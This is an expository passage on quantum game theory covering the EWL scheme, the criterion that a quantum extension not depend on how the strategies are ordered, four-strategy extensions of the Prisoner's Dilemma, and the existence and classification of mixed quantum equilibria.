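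Reordering the rows or columns of a payoff table doesn't change the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, listing player 2's defection before cooperation moves the payoffs to different cells, but both players still have the same choices with the same outcomes. Game theorists call two games strongly isomorphic if their strategies can be paired so that matching strategy profiles give each player the same payoffs.

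In the EWL scheme, however, the order of the strategies in the table determines what the moves do. A player plays the first strategy by leaving the qubit alone and the second by flipping it. If the columns are swapped, player 2 defects by leaving the qubit alone and cooperates by flipping it. The classical game is still the same, and the criterion requires the quantum game to stay the same too, apart from the names of its moves.

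Frąckiewicz, Gorczyca-Goraj and Szopa (2024), in *Permissible four-strategy quantum extensions of classical games*, turn this into a test on the list of moves. They state the test using three angles, but it amounts to pairing each move U with "U, then flip". The flip σx commutes with J†, so a flip at the end of a player's turn reverses that player's measured result. Renaming the player's two strategies undoes the reversal, so "U, then flip" gives exactly the same payoffs in the renamed game as U gave in the original. In the notation (w, x, y, z), the partner of a move is (−x, w, z, −y), so C and D are partners, as are Q and iσy.

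A set of moves passes if, for each of its moves, it also contains either the move's partner or another move that gives the same payoffs as that partner against every move in the set. Both the full set SU(2) and the set of four basic moves pass.

### Why the 1999 set fails

The two-parameter set contains Q but not its partner iσy. iσy earns 5 against Q, but at maximal entanglement no move in the set earns more than 3 against Q, so none can replace iσy.

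The moves C, D and Q are enough to show the consequence. With the table in its usual order, mutual Q is a strict equilibrium that pays each player 3. Now swap player 2's columns, so that player 2 defects by leaving the qubit alone. At maximal entanglement the same three physical moves give these payoffs:

| | Player 2 leaves | Player 2 flips | Player 2: Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 leaves** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
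| **Player 1 flips** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| **Player 1: Q** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If player 2 plays "leave", player 1 does best with Q. Player 2 then prefers Q as well, player 1 responds with "leave", and player 2 goes back to "leave". If player 2 plays "flip", player 1 also plays "flip", player 2 switches to Q, and the players enter the same cycle.

The effect also occurs with the whole 1999 set, not just with three moves. In *Nash Equilibria of Quantum Games in the Special Two-Parameter Strategy Space*, Frąckiewicz, Szopa and colleagues (2022) recall Frąckiewicz's earlier result that swapping the columns stops the players from reaching the Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

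The 1999 set can be defended consistently by treating the first strategy as special because the qubits start in |CC⟩, but this adds a rule about the order of the strategies that the classical game does not contain. In matching pennies, for example, the referee would have no basis for deciding whether heads or tails should come first.

A single move can be added to C and D only if it is equivalent to its own partner. Q is not, so adding it alone makes the quantum game depend on the order of the table. Frąckiewicz and Szopa (2024), in *Permissible extensions of classical to quantum games combining three strategies*, find three types of extension that avoid this dependence. One is identical to the original classical game, and the other two differ from it significantly.

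### Five classes with two new moves

When two new moves pass, they are usually each other's partners. Frąckiewicz and colleagues solve the resulting equations at maximal entanglement and find five classes. In the table below, the weight of a basic move is the square of its coefficient. The coefficients also need suitable signs.

| Class | First new move | Second new move |
|---|---|---|
| A | C with weight a, Q with weight 1 − a | D with weight a, iσy with weight 1 − a |
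| B | all four basic moves, ¼ each | all four, ¼ each, with suitable signs |
| C | C and Q with t/2 each, D and iσy with (1 − t)/2 each | the same, with t and 1 − t exchanged |
| D | C and D (type D1) or Q and iσy (type D2), with weights t and 1 − t | the same two, with the weights exchanged |
| E | C with weight t, iσy with weight 1 − t | D with weight t, Q with weight 1 − t |

When a = 0, class A consists of the four basic moves. When a = 1, its new moves duplicate C and D. Class B includes the pair (C − D − iσy + Q)/2 and (−C + D − iσy + Q)/2.

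Class C gives the same payoffs as class B at t = ½, and its payoffs approach those of class A with a = ½ as t approaches 1. The classification also contains types A2 and E2, which are the class A and class E lists with the new moves in the other order. E2 also replaces t with 1 − t.

Players in these games choose one of four moves, possibly at random, but may not superpose them further. Each extension can therefore be written as an ordinary four-by-four payoff table, and checking its sixteen cells finds all the pure equilibria.

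### Class B worked through

In class B, every pair of moves that includes a new one makes the four measured results equally likely. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, each player then expects (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: either new move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| **Player 1: D** | 5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| **Player 1: either new move** | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

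Mutual defection is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches from D to a new move raises their payoff from 1 to 2.25. Any pair of new moves is an equilibrium, since neither player can change their payoff by switching. Defection against a new move is also an equilibrium, because the defector would get 2.25 with any move, and the opponent would drop to 1 by switching to D or to 0 by switching to C. Cooperation against a new move is not an equilibrium, because the opponent could get 5 by defecting. That leaves eight pure equilibria, each giving both players 2.25.

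None of the eight equilibria is strict, because in each of them at least one player is indifferent among all four moves, including C. The defector who faces a new move has no reason to keep defecting, but the equilibrium depends on the defector doing so, because the opponent would want to defect if the defector switched to C.

For other payoffs, it helps to rescale. Subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs, or dividing them by a positive number, does not change any best reply, and this also holds in the quantum game because expected payoffs are averages. One can therefore set the payoff for cooperating alone to 0 and for defecting alone to 1, and write r for the payoff from mutual cooperation and p for the payoff from mutual defection. The usual payoffs give r = 3/5 and p = 1/5. The results below also assume 2r > 1, which means the pair does better by both cooperating than by taking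 turns defecting.

A new move in class B earns (1 + r + p)/4. Mutual defection survives when p is at least that much, which rearranges to

p ≥ (1 + r)/3.

In the original units, the payoff for mutual defection must be at least the average of the other three payoffs. If those are 3, 0 and 5, it must lie between 8/3 and 3, so the players would gain little by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Above this threshold, mutual defection is a strict equilibrium and D against a new move is no longer an equilibrium, but pairs of new moves remain equilibria whatever the payoffs are.

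### The other four classes

Frąckiewicz, Gorczyca-Goraj and colleagues (2025) check all sixteen cells for each class in *Nash Equilibria in Four-Strategy Quantum Extensions of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. No cell in which either player uses C is an equilibrium in any of the proper four-move games, but the equilibria among the other cells vary widely.

Class A has the most complicated conditions. With k = 1 + p − r, they are:

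| Profile in class A | Equilibrium when |
|---|---|
| D against the first new move | a is at least ¼ and p/k, and at most (1 − r)/k |
| Both use the first new move | a is between ½ − ½√(p/k) and ¼ |
| Both use the second new move | a is at least ½ + ½√((1 − r)/k), or, if p ≥ 3 − 3r, between ¼ and ½ − ½√((1 − r)/k) |
| D against the second new move | a = 1, or a is between (1 − r)/k and ¼ |
| First new move against the second | a = ¼ and r ≤ 1 − 3p |
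| Mutual D | a = 1 |

Some of these ranges are empty for some payoffs. For example, the first is nonempty only when p + r ≤ 1, and the second only when r ≥ 1 − 3p. For D against the second new move, the published proposition allows values of a up to 1. This is an error because the inequality in its proof, (r − p)(a − 1)(4a − 1) ≥ 0, excludes every value between ¼ and 1.

With the usual payoffs, pure equilibria exist in three separate ranges of a. For a between about 0.21 and 0.25, both players use the first new move and earn between 1.5 and 1.67. For a between 1/3 and 2/3, one player defects and earns 5a while the other uses the first new move and earns 5 − 5a. For a above about 0.91, both use the second new move and earn at most 1.67. There is no pure equilibrium for any other value of a, including a = 0, which corresponds to the four basic moves.

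The best case is a = ½, where the first new move is (C + Q)/√2. Defecting against it gives DC or CD with equal probability, so each player expects 2.5. Unlike the equilibria of class B, this one is strict, because either player would earn only 2, 1 or 0 by switching. The players still have to settle who defects, as they do throughout the range from 1/3 to 2/3. Away from a = ½ they also both prefer the same role, which is defecting if a is above ½ and using the new move if it is below.

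In class C, it is an equilibrium for one player to play D and the other a new move when p + r < 1 and the combined weight m of C and Q in that new move is at least 1/2. With the usual payoffs, each player then earns 2 + m/2, which rises from 2.25 at m = 1/2 towards 2.5 as m approaches 1. Mutual defection can remain an equilibrium in class C only if p ≥ (1 + r)/3, the same threshold as in class B, and even then only for some values of t.

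The new moves in type D1 superpose only C and D, so they act like weighted coin tosses between the two, and mutual defection remains the only pure equilibrium for all payoffs. The new moves in type D2 superpose Q and iσy, and the game then has no pure equilibrium for any payoffs. Both types pass the renaming criterion with the same weights t and 1 − t, so passing it does not guarantee that the classical equilibrium survives.

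In class E, let t be the weight of D in the superposition of D and Q. If t is at least ½, the only pure equilibrium is for both players to use this superposition. With the usual payoffs, each player then earns 3 − t − t², which is 2.25 at t = ½ and falls towards 1 as the move approaches D. If t is less than ½, there is no pure equilibrium, because the best replies form a cycle through all four moves. The best reply to C is D, the best reply to D is the superposition of D and Q, the best reply to that is the superposition of C and iσy, and the best reply to that is C.

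With the usual payoffs, the largest equal payoff in a pure equilibrium across all five classes is 2.5, less than the 3 each player would get from full cooperation. Frąckiewicz and colleagues (2025) conclude that the extensions bring the players closer to a Pareto-optimal result but don't achieve one, and that earlier results that did achieve one relied on sets of moves that fail the criterion.

The figure of 2.5 depends on the payoffs. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4.75, mutual defection gives each 1.5, and the other two payoffs are 0 and 5. In class A with a = 0.2, D against the second new move is a strict equilibrium that leads to CC with probability 0.8 and to DD otherwise. Each player's expected payoff is 4.1, which is much closer to 4.75 than to 1.5.

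### A continuous set that passes

The criterion does not force the players to choose from a short list. Frąckiewicz and colleagues (2022) study a set with two continuous angles, like the 1999 set, that contains the partner of every move. At maximal entanglement, they allow

U = cos(φ/2) [cos(θ/2) C + sin(θ/2) D] + sin(φ/2) [cos(θ/2) Q − sin(θ/2) iσy].

In components, these are the moves for which wy + xz = 0. All four basic moves satisfy this condition, so a player can still answer Q with iσy, and both players choosing Q is not an equilibrium.

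Whether this game has a pure equilibrium depends on the classical payoffs. If one cell is best for both players, an equilibrium leads to it, as in the full set. The smaller set also has equilibria that the full set lacks. If the players do not disagree about which of the two cells on the table's main diagonal is better, and do not disagree about which of the two cells off it is better, the game has an equilibrium in which θ is 90 degrees for both players. Each player then earns the average of their better diagonal payoff and their better off-diagonal payoff.

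Frąckiewicz and colleagues give this example:

| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first** | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1: second** | 3, 4 | 2, 1 |

The classical game has no pure equilibrium, and its mixed equilibrium gives each player an expected payoff of 2.5. Both players prefer (4, 2) to (2, 1) on the diagonal and (3, 4) to (1, 3) off the diagonal. The quantum game therefore has a pure equilibrium in which (4, 2) and (3, 4) are equally likely, so the players' expected payoffs are 3.5 and 3.

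This equilibrium disappears if the rules allow every unitary move. In one version, player 2 uses (C + D)/√2. Player 1 could then earn 4 instead of 3.5 by using (C − iσy)/√2, which leads to the top left cell with certainty. This move has wy = −½ and xz = 0, so it lies outside the two-parameter set. The equilibrium depends on a restriction, as mutual Q did, but this restriction treats the two classical strategies alike.

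Matching pennies also gains a pure equilibrium. If both players use (C + D)/√2, each expects zero whatever they switch to, so neither gains by switching. But this is only the classical even mixture, which each player now carries out with a single quantum move.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has no pure equilibrium in this set if 2r > 1. Whatever the opponent plays, a player has a reply that can result only in mutual cooperation or in that player alone defecting, so in equilibrium each player must earn at least the payoff for mutual cooperation. Because 2r > 1, both can do so only if the result is CC with certainty. But either player could then switch to a move that makes them the only defector, so the profile is not an equilibrium. The same argument covers versions of Chicken in which mutual cooperation pays more than taking turns, and a separate one rules out pure equilibria in the Battle of the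 Sexes.

### Has anyone solved the original game?

A set of quantum moves that passes the criterion gives the same answer however the classical table is written, but the quantum game may still be a different game from the classical one. Van Enk and Pike compare quantum games with Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers on a quantum computer. Shor's algorithm solves the same problem that classical computers try to solve, and they knew of no efficient classical way to do it. They argue that the quantum Prisoner's Dilemma does not solve the original classical game, and that what it does can be done efficiently by classical means.

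Van Enk and Pike base their argument on the payoff table for C, D and Q at maximal entanglement. In that table, the solution is for both players to choose Q, but a referee could produce the same payoffs by applying a written rule instead of using qubits, so nothing in the table is quantum mechanical. The quantum scheme has therefore solved a game with three strategies rather than the prisoners' game, which has two. Van Enk and Pike accept that a new solution always needs new rules, but they ask whether the problem behind the game reasonably allows them.

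The renaming criterion does not answer this objection, because a larger game can be well defined and still be a different game. Frąckiewicz and colleagues (2025) remark that the players need not know that the game is quantum and can simply choose among the available strategies, which supports van Enk and Pike. A referee could offer the class B extension without qubits by letting either player call for a random draw among the four cells. The two extra options would raise the equilibrium payoff from 1 to 2.25 without solving the original dilemma.

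Frąckiewicz (2020), in *Nonclassical rules in quantum games*, recounts an exchange over the Hawk-Dove game, which resembles Chicken. Vyas and Benjamin argued that the EWL scheme lets the players reach a result they cannot reach in the classical game. Groisman replied in *When quantum games can be played classically* that their scheme had changed the rules, so it did not extend the original game.

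Frąckiewicz argues that a three-by-three table leaves out part of the quantum game. In matching pennies at maximal entanglement, the players can be given a third move, N = (C + iσy)/√2. In the table for C, D and N, every cell involving N has a payoff of zero, so mutual N is an equilibrium. This changes if the players can also superpose C and D. In the classical game, such superpositions would make no difference because they act like weighted coins, but against N the amplitudes interfere. If player 1 uses N and player 2 uses (C + D)/√2, the pennies differ with certainty and player 2 gets 1, whereas tossing a coin between C and D would give player 2 zero on average. Mutual N is no longer an equilibrium, and the enlarged game has no pure equilibrium. Frąckiewicz ran this pair of moves on an IBM quantum computer and got the predicted result with probability close to one.

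This shows that a small table can give the wrong equilibria for a game with superpositions, but it does not rule out a classical referee running the game. Van Enk and Pike had already noted that one can calculate the result from all the operations and wavefunctions, which takes more work but reproduces the interference. According to *Investigations in quantum games using EPR-type set-ups*, their position is that the quantum solution can then be defended only for its efficiency, which is irrelevant in a game played once. Even if interference made the enlarged game truly quantum, it would still be an enlarged version of the original game.

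### What a mediator could achieve

Correlated equilibrium can separate the effect of shared randomness from the effect of new rules, because the mediator only gives advice. The players still choose between C and D and receive the classical payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, D strictly dominates C, so neither player would follow advice to cooperate. Landsburg notes that mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium.

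An entangled pair does not help either if the players use it as a mediator, each measuring their own qubit and announcing C or D after seeing the result. Landsburg shows that every equilibrium of such a game is a correlated equilibrium of the classical one, so the prisoners still defect.

The EWL scheme avoids this limit because, as with the sealed pennies in the Marinatto-Weber scheme, the players must commit to their moves before anyone knows the result. In the class A equilibrium with a payoff of 2.5, for example, neither player can find out whether the result is CD or DC in time to switch. Landsburg therefore distinguishes quantum randomisation, where the players read their own qubits, from quantum communication, where the qubits carry their moves to the referee. Equilibria that use quantum communication seem to have no natural interpretation as correlated equilibria.

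Mediators can help in other games. In Landsburg's example, the players receive 2 and 1 at (C, D), 1 and 2 at (D, C), and nothing if they choose the same move. If they measure an entangled pair at angles 90 degrees apart, they always choose different moves and each get an average payoff of 1.5. A coin toss that both can see would give them the same average payoff.

However, some correlated equilibria stop being equilibria when the players can choose what to measure. Suppose a signal X differs from player 2's signal with probability ¾, and a signal Y differs from it with probability 5/6. Following X is a correlated equilibrium if player 1 sees only X, but if player 1 can observe either signal, they will follow Y.

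Van Enk and Pike end their critique by suggesting games that use correlations no classical device can produce, with the qubits kept apart when the players measure them. Landsburg describes one in which the players have private information. Each player sees red or green, with all four combinations equally likely, and then announces C or D. If both saw red, they each earn 1 if their announcements match. Otherwise, they each earn 1 if their announcements differ. With any classical signals, including shared ones, the best equilibrium gives each player an average payoff of 0.75. If the players measure an entangled pair, with angles that depend on the colours they saw, they can reach an equilibrium with an average payoff of about 0.85. The players still announce only C or D and the payoff table is unchanged, so the entangled pair is the only addition.

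## When randomising over quantum moves guarantees an equilibrium

With maximal entanglement and every unitary move allowed, the Prisoner's Dilemma and matching pennies have no pure equilibrium, because each player can undo the other's move. The players can also randomise, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between C and Q. If they may use any probability distribution over the unitary moves, every two-by-two game has at least one equilibrium at any level of entanglement.

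### Meyer's theorems

The first results on when randomising over quantum moves guarantees an equilibrium are in Meyer's 1999 paper, which describes a game played with a penny in a box. The quantum player moves twice, and the opponent moves once in between. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1.

When Picard has only classical moves, the quantum player wins every time by playing H twice, so this strategy is in equilibrium with any chance of flipping that Picard might choose. Meyer's first theorem is that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player with quantum moves can expect to do at least as well against a classical opponent as with an optimal classical mix. This is because a quantum move with a suitably chosen phase gives the same outcome probabilities as a random flip, so the quantum player can always copy the classical strategy.

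Picard's defeat depends on what counts as a classical move. Bostanci and Watrous (2021), in *Quantum game theory and the complexity of approximating quantum Nash equilibria*, object that Meyer's classical player flips the penny without disturbing its superposition, which leaves him open to exploitation. Quantum information theory more often assumes that a system loses its superposition when a classical player handles it. On that assumption, Picard can win half the time by flipping the penny with probability ½.

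The second theorem shows that the game has no pure equilibrium when Picard can make quantum moves too. If the three moves together leave the penny in any state other than certain heads, his opponent could have won by choosing a last move that undoes the first two. If they leave it in any state other than certain tails, Picard could have won by choosing a middle move that makes the whole sequence act as a flip. The penny cannot be certain to show both heads and tails, so at least one player can always gain by switching moves.

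Meyer's third theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game if both players can randomise over quantum moves. In the penny game, Picard can choose each of the four basic moves with probability ¼, and the penny then shows heads half the time whatever the quantum player does. The quantum player can also force even odds by flipping the penny at random at the end. Neither can improve on this, so each has an expected payoff of zero.

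Meyer proves the third theorem in one sentence. Mixed quantum moves form a compact convex set, so Glicksberg's 1952 extension of Nash's theorem applies.

### What a fixed-point proof needs

Proofs of this type map each strategy profile to the set of profiles in which each player uses a best response to the other's original strategy. A profile that belongs to its own set is a Nash equilibrium. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a profile exists, under certain conditions, when a finite list of numbers describes each strategy. Glicksberg's version also covers strategies that take infinitely many numbers to describe.

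The conditions are:

- The strategy set is compact. For strategies described by finitely many numbers, this means that the set is bounded and includes all its limit points.
- The strategy set is convex, so it contains every weighted average of any two strategies.
- Payoffs change continuously as the strategies change.
- The best responses to any given strategy form a convex set.

A game may have no equilibrium if its strategy sets are not compact. Suppose the classical Prisoner's Dilemma let players defect with any probability below 1, but not with certainty. A player who defects with probability 0.99 would do better with 0.999, and better still with 0.9999. No strategy is a best response, whatever the opponent does, so the game has no equilibrium.

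Without convexity, best responses can jump from one strategy to another, so an equilibrium may not exist. In matching pennies with pure strategies only, one player always gains by switching between heads and tails. Mixed strategies add the intermediate choices, including the equilibrium in which each player chooses heads with probability one half.

### Why pure quantum moves do not qualify

The set of unitary moves is compact, and payoffs depend continuously on the moves. But the moves (w, x, y, z) lie on the surface of a sphere in four dimensions, so the average of two different moves lies inside the sphere and is not a move.

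The set of best responses has the same defect, since it is the intersection of the sphere with a linear subspace. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at s = 1/3, iσy and Q are both best replies to D and earn 5/3. So is every superposition of them with real coefficients whose squares sum to one. These replies form a circle, which does not contain the line segments between its points. Allowing points inside the sphere would not help, because the payoff formula squares the components. The midpoint of iσy and Q would earn only 5/6, half of what either move earns, so it would not be a best reply.

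Khan and Humble (2016), in *No fixed-point guarantee of Nash equilibrium in quantum games*, reach the same conclusion for a model in which players choose quantum states instead of moves and the payoff is the average value of the measured result. For example, if a player earns 1 when a qubit gives 1 and nothing when it gives 0, the states (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 both earn ½. Their average points along |0⟩ and earns nothing, so the states that earn at least ½ do not form a convex set. The fixed-point theorem therefore does not guarantee an equilibrium, although a particular game may still have a pure one, as the quantum Stag Hunt does.

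Khan and Humble propose a different payoff and argue that it restores the guarantee. Each player's payoff is the overlap, or inner product, between the state the game produces and the state that player prefers. The overlap is linear, so the overlap for an average of two states is the average of their overlaps. They have in mind tasks such as preparing a quantum state in the presence of errors, with notional players who each want a different result.

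The set of pure states is not convex, even when the payoff is linear. Khan and Humble (2018), in *Nash embedding and equilibrium in pure quantum states*, try to overcome this with another of Nash's theorems, which places a curved space inside ordinary Euclidean space without changing its distances. They fill in the embedded set to make it convex and look for a fixed point there. They then need a retraction, a continuous map from the filled-in set onto the embedded set that leaves every point of the embedded set in place.

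No such map exists for the full set of pure states. Khan and Humble acknowledge this for a single qubit, whose pure states form an ordinary sphere, since no retraction carries a solid ball onto its surface. They regard the problem as harmless because a game has at least two players. But the problem remains when two players hold a qubit each, because each player still has a sphere of states. That sphere can shrink continuously to a point inside the filled-in body. A retraction would turn this into a way of shrinking the sphere to a point within itself, which is impossible. Khan and Humble's construction could still work for a restricted set of states, such as a hemisphere.

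The overlap is also an awkward payoff because it is a complex number, and the players need a way to rank its values. Ranking by the real part keeps the payoff linear, but multiplying a state by −1, which has no observable effect, then reverses the payoff's sign. Ranking by magnitude avoids this problem, but the payoff is then no longer linear.

### The proof for every entanglement level

Randomising over moves is a simpler way to guarantee an equilibrium, and Khan and Humble accept that it works. Ferraris and Umanità give a full proof for two-by-two games, in six steps. They allow a mixed strategy to be any probability distribution over SU(2), whether it covers a few moves or all of them.

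1. **The strategy set is convex and compact.** To average two distributions, a player tosses a coin and follows one or the other, which is again a distribution. For compactness, Ferraris and Umanità say that distributions converge when the average of every continuous function of the move converges. SU(2) is closed and bounded, so probability has nowhere to escape to, and every sequence of distributions has a subsequence that converges to another distribution.
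2. **Payoffs are continuous in the moves.** A small change in either unitary move makes only a small change in the final state, and therefore in the outcome probabilities.
3. **Expected payoffs are continuous in the distributions.** If both players' distributions converge, so do the expected payoffs.
4. **Best responses exist and form a convex set.** A continuous payoff reaches its maximum on a compact set. If two distributions both reach it, any mixture of them does too, because a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own distribution.
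5. **Limits of best responses are best responses.** Suppose each distribution in a sequence is a best response to the matching one in an opponent's sequence, and both sequences converge. By step 3, no alternative can do better in the limit if none did better along the way.
6. **The fixed-point theorem applies.** Some pair of distributions is therefore a best response to itself, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

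Entanglement affects only the payoff function, which is continuous for every γ, so the proof covers all EWL games.

Step 3 needs a small correction. To compare two payoff functions, Ferraris and Umanità pick the opposing move at which the functions differ most and treat it as fixed, but that move can change along the sequence. The conclusion still holds because each payoff is a polynomial in the components of the two moves. The expected payoff therefore depends on each distribution only through a finite list of averages, and these converge.

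They also extend the result to smaller sets of moves, but there they claim too much. They require the set only to be locally compact, so it may lack some of its limit points. The superpositions cos(θ/2) C + sin(θ/2) D, with θ from 0 up to but not including 180 degrees, form such a set. Restricting players to these moves reproduces the game in which nobody may defect with certainty, which has no equilibrium. The proof does work for closed sets, such as the 1999 two-parameter set.

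Ferraris and Umanità present their theorem as filling a gap below maximal entanglement, but Lee and Johnson had already proved a closely related result in *Efficiency and formalism of quantum games* (2003). They showed that an equilibrium exists for any starting state if the players may apply every physically possible operation to their qubits, including some that randomising over unitary moves cannot reproduce, such as discarding the qubit and sending back a fresh one. Each operation is described by a matrix, the matrices form a compact convex set, and payoffs are linear in them, so Kakutani's theorem is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. Ferraris and Umanità's 2026 theorem covers players who have only unitary moves and a source of randomness. An equilibrium of that game might no longer be an equilibrium if the players could also use the other operations.

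### Why four moves are enough

Landsburg proved that any mixed strategy in an EWL game, however complicated its distribution over SU(2), is equivalent to one that uses at most four perpendicular moves. Replacing the first strategy with the second changes neither player's payoff, whatever the opponent does.

Payoffs are quadratic in the components of a player's move, so the expected payoff depends on the player's distribution only through the averages of w², x², wx and the other products of two components. These ten averages form a symmetric four-by-four matrix with four perpendicular eigenvectors, each of which is a move. The eigenvalues are non-negative and sum to one, so they can serve as probabilities. Playing the four moves with those probabilities gives the same ten averages as the original distribution. For example, choosing C, D, iσy or Q with probability ¼ each gives the same expected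 payoff as picking a move uniformly from all of SU(2).

Landsburg worked with maximal entanglement, but his reduction to four moves needs only quadratic payoffs. Ferraris and Umanità establish these for every entanglement level γ, so the reduction holds at every level. They nevertheless say that it fails when entanglement is not maximal, because it relies on transferring an operation from one qubit to the other. Landsburg's later results need that property, but the reduction doesn't.

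The same matrices give a shorter existence proof. They form a nine-dimensional compact convex set, and each player's expected payoff is linear in each player's matrix, so the proof can use Kakutani's original theorem instead of the infinite-dimensional version.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The theorem says that an equilibrium exists but not what it looks like. Eisert and Wilkens (2000), in *Quantum Games*, give one for the Prisoner's Dilemma at maximal entanglement. Player 1 chooses C or Q with equal probability, and player 2 chooses D or iσy with equal probability. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

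| | Player 2: D | Player 2: iσy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **Player 1: Q** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

This has the same pattern as matching pennies. In every cell, one player gets the whole payoff and the other wants to switch. Mixing evenly gives each player an average of 2.5.

To confirm that neither can gain, the other two basic moves have to be checked as well. Against player 2's mix, the four moves earn player 1:

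- C: (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5
- D: (1 + 3)/2 = 2
- iσy: (3 + 1)/2 = 2
- Q: (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5

The payoff matrices against D and iσy are both diagonal, so their average is too. A general move therefore earns 2.5(w² + z²) + 2(x² + y²), which cannot exceed 2.5. Randomising over several moves averages such payoffs, so it cannot earn more than 2.5 either. Player 2 faces an even mix of C and Q, and the same calculation applies with the roles of the moves exchanged, so D and iσy earn 2.5 while C and Q earn 2. The profile is an equilibrium, but not a strict one, because each player has other strategies that also earn 2.5.

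The players still have to agree on who mixes which pair. If both mix C and Q, or both mix D and iσy, each has an expected payoff of only 2.

Whether this equilibrium gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation depends on the game's payoffs, as Flitney and Abbott remark of mixed quantum equilibria in general. If T is the payoff for defecting alone and S the payoff for cooperating alone, each player gets (T + S)/2 on average. The usual values, T = 5 and S = 0, give 2.5, which is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. Raising T to 7 gives 3.5.

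A second equilibrium needs no such agreement. If a player chooses each of the four basic moves with probability ¼, all four outcomes are equally likely whatever the opponent does. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to do this, and Landsburg gives the payoff as 2.25 each. This is less than 2.5, but a player can secure it without knowing the opponent's choice. Eisert and colleagues had already mentioned a pair of strategies worth 2.25 in a note to their 1999 paper. They found that allowing a wider range of strategies replaces the mutual Q equilibrium with a continuous family of equilibria and one isolated equilibrium, and they expected players to focus on the isolated one.

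At maximal entanglement, mixing evenly over all four moves is an equilibrium of every two-by-two game, because neither player can influence the result by deviating. Proving that an equilibrium exists therefore hardly requires a fixed-point theorem in this case. At lower entanglement, the even mix no longer makes the opponent indifferent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who faces it earns 3 − 0.75s by defecting and only 1.5 + 0.75s by cooperating.

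The payoffs of the four basic moves at other levels give an explicit equilibrium for every s:

| Entanglement level | Equilibrium | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| s up to 2/3 | Both players mix D and iσy equally | 1 + s each |
| s from 2/3 to 1 | One mixes C and Q equally, the other D and iσy | 2.5s for the first, 5 − 2.5s for the second |

In the first row, a player who faces an even mix of D and iσy earns 1 + s from either of those moves and 2.5s from C or Q, so C or Q is better once s exceeds 2/3. In the second row, the player who mixes D and iσy earns 5 − 2.5s and would earn 3 − s from C or Q. All the matrices are diagonal, so no other unitary move does better.

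Above s = 1/3, best replies among the basic moves run in a cycle, so pure moves give no equilibrium, but randomising does. At s = ½ each player earns 1.5, compared with 1 in the classical game. The second kind of equilibrium begins at s = 2/3 with payoffs of 5/3 and 10/3, and the gap between them closes as the entanglement approaches its maximum. The existence of these mixtures does not show whether players who adjust their strategies from round to round would ever reach them.

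### Landsburg's classification

Landsburg classified all the mixed equilibria at maximal entanglement. His main theorem covers generic games, in which each player's four payoffs are all different and so are the six sums of pairs of those payoffs. The usual Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies, since its payoffs are 0, 1, 3 and 5, and their pairwise sums are 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8.

Many equilibria differ only by operations of the two players that cancel each other. Counting such profiles as one, and treating equivalent mixed strategies as the same, every equilibrium of a generic game takes one of five forms:

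- Each player uses four perpendicular moves with probability ¼ each.
- Each player mixes three of the four basic moves.
- Each player mixes two perpendicular moves with probability ½ each, and the two pairs lie in parallel planes.
- Each player mixes two perpendicular moves, possibly with unequal probabilities, and the components of the moves satisfy a strict algebraic condition that Landsburg calls being "fully intertwined".
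- Each player uses a single basic move.

The Prisoner's Dilemma equilibrium with a payoff of 2.25 has the first form, and the one with a payoff of 2.5 has the third. The last form requires a cell in the payoff table that is best for both players. Landsburg sorted the intertwined cases into about fifteen families, and for all but one of them, you can easily tell by inspection whether a given set of moves belongs.

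The classification narrows the search, but a profile of the right form is not necessarily an equilibrium. One still has to compare payoffs in the specific game.

#### The payoff floor

Landsburg also found that in any equilibrium of a two-by-two game at maximal entanglement, whether or not the game is generic, each player's payoff is at least the average of their four classical payoffs.

In equilibrium, a player earns at least the average of their four payoffs in the game's payoff table. The proof uses the payoff matrix that the player faces. Against any move by the opponent, the player has four perpendicular moves that each lead to a different cell of the table, so the matrix's eigenvalues sum to the total of the four payoffs. Averaging over an opponent's mixed strategy does not change that total. A player in equilibrium earns the largest of the four eigenvalues, which is at least their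 average.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the floor is 2.25, more than twice the payoff for mutual defection. It does not hold at lower entanglement. At s = ½, for instance, the players each get only 1.5 in the equilibrium where both mix D and iσy.

In a zero-sum game, the floor fixes the payoffs completely. Each player must earn at least their own average, and the two averages sum to zero, so neither can earn more. This can leave a player worse off than in the classical game. Suppose player 2 pays player 1 these amounts:

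| | Player 2: first | Player 2: second |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first** | 2 | 3 |
| **Player 1: second** | 0 | −1 |

In the classical game, player 1 prefers the first row whatever player 2 does. Player 2's best response is the first column, so player 1 gets 2. In every equilibrium of the maximally entangled game, player 1 gets the average of their four classical payoffs, (2 + 3 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1.

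Landsburg shows that Player 1 would not gain by throwing away the entangled qubit and returning an ordinary one to avoid the quantum game. If one player does this, the referee's measurement gives all four results with equal probability. That player's expected payoff is then the average of the four payoffs, which is no more than the player gets in any equilibrium. The equilibria therefore remain equilibria even if the players may substitute their own qubits.

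### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

When each player has a single qubit, a few matrices are enough to check a candidate equilibrium. Checking takes more work when the players have larger quantum systems or act over several rounds. Bostanci and Watrous study such games, in which the players exchange quantum systems with a referee over any fixed number of rounds and may keep a private quantum memory. The EWL scheme is a one-round case, provided the players may apply every physical operation.

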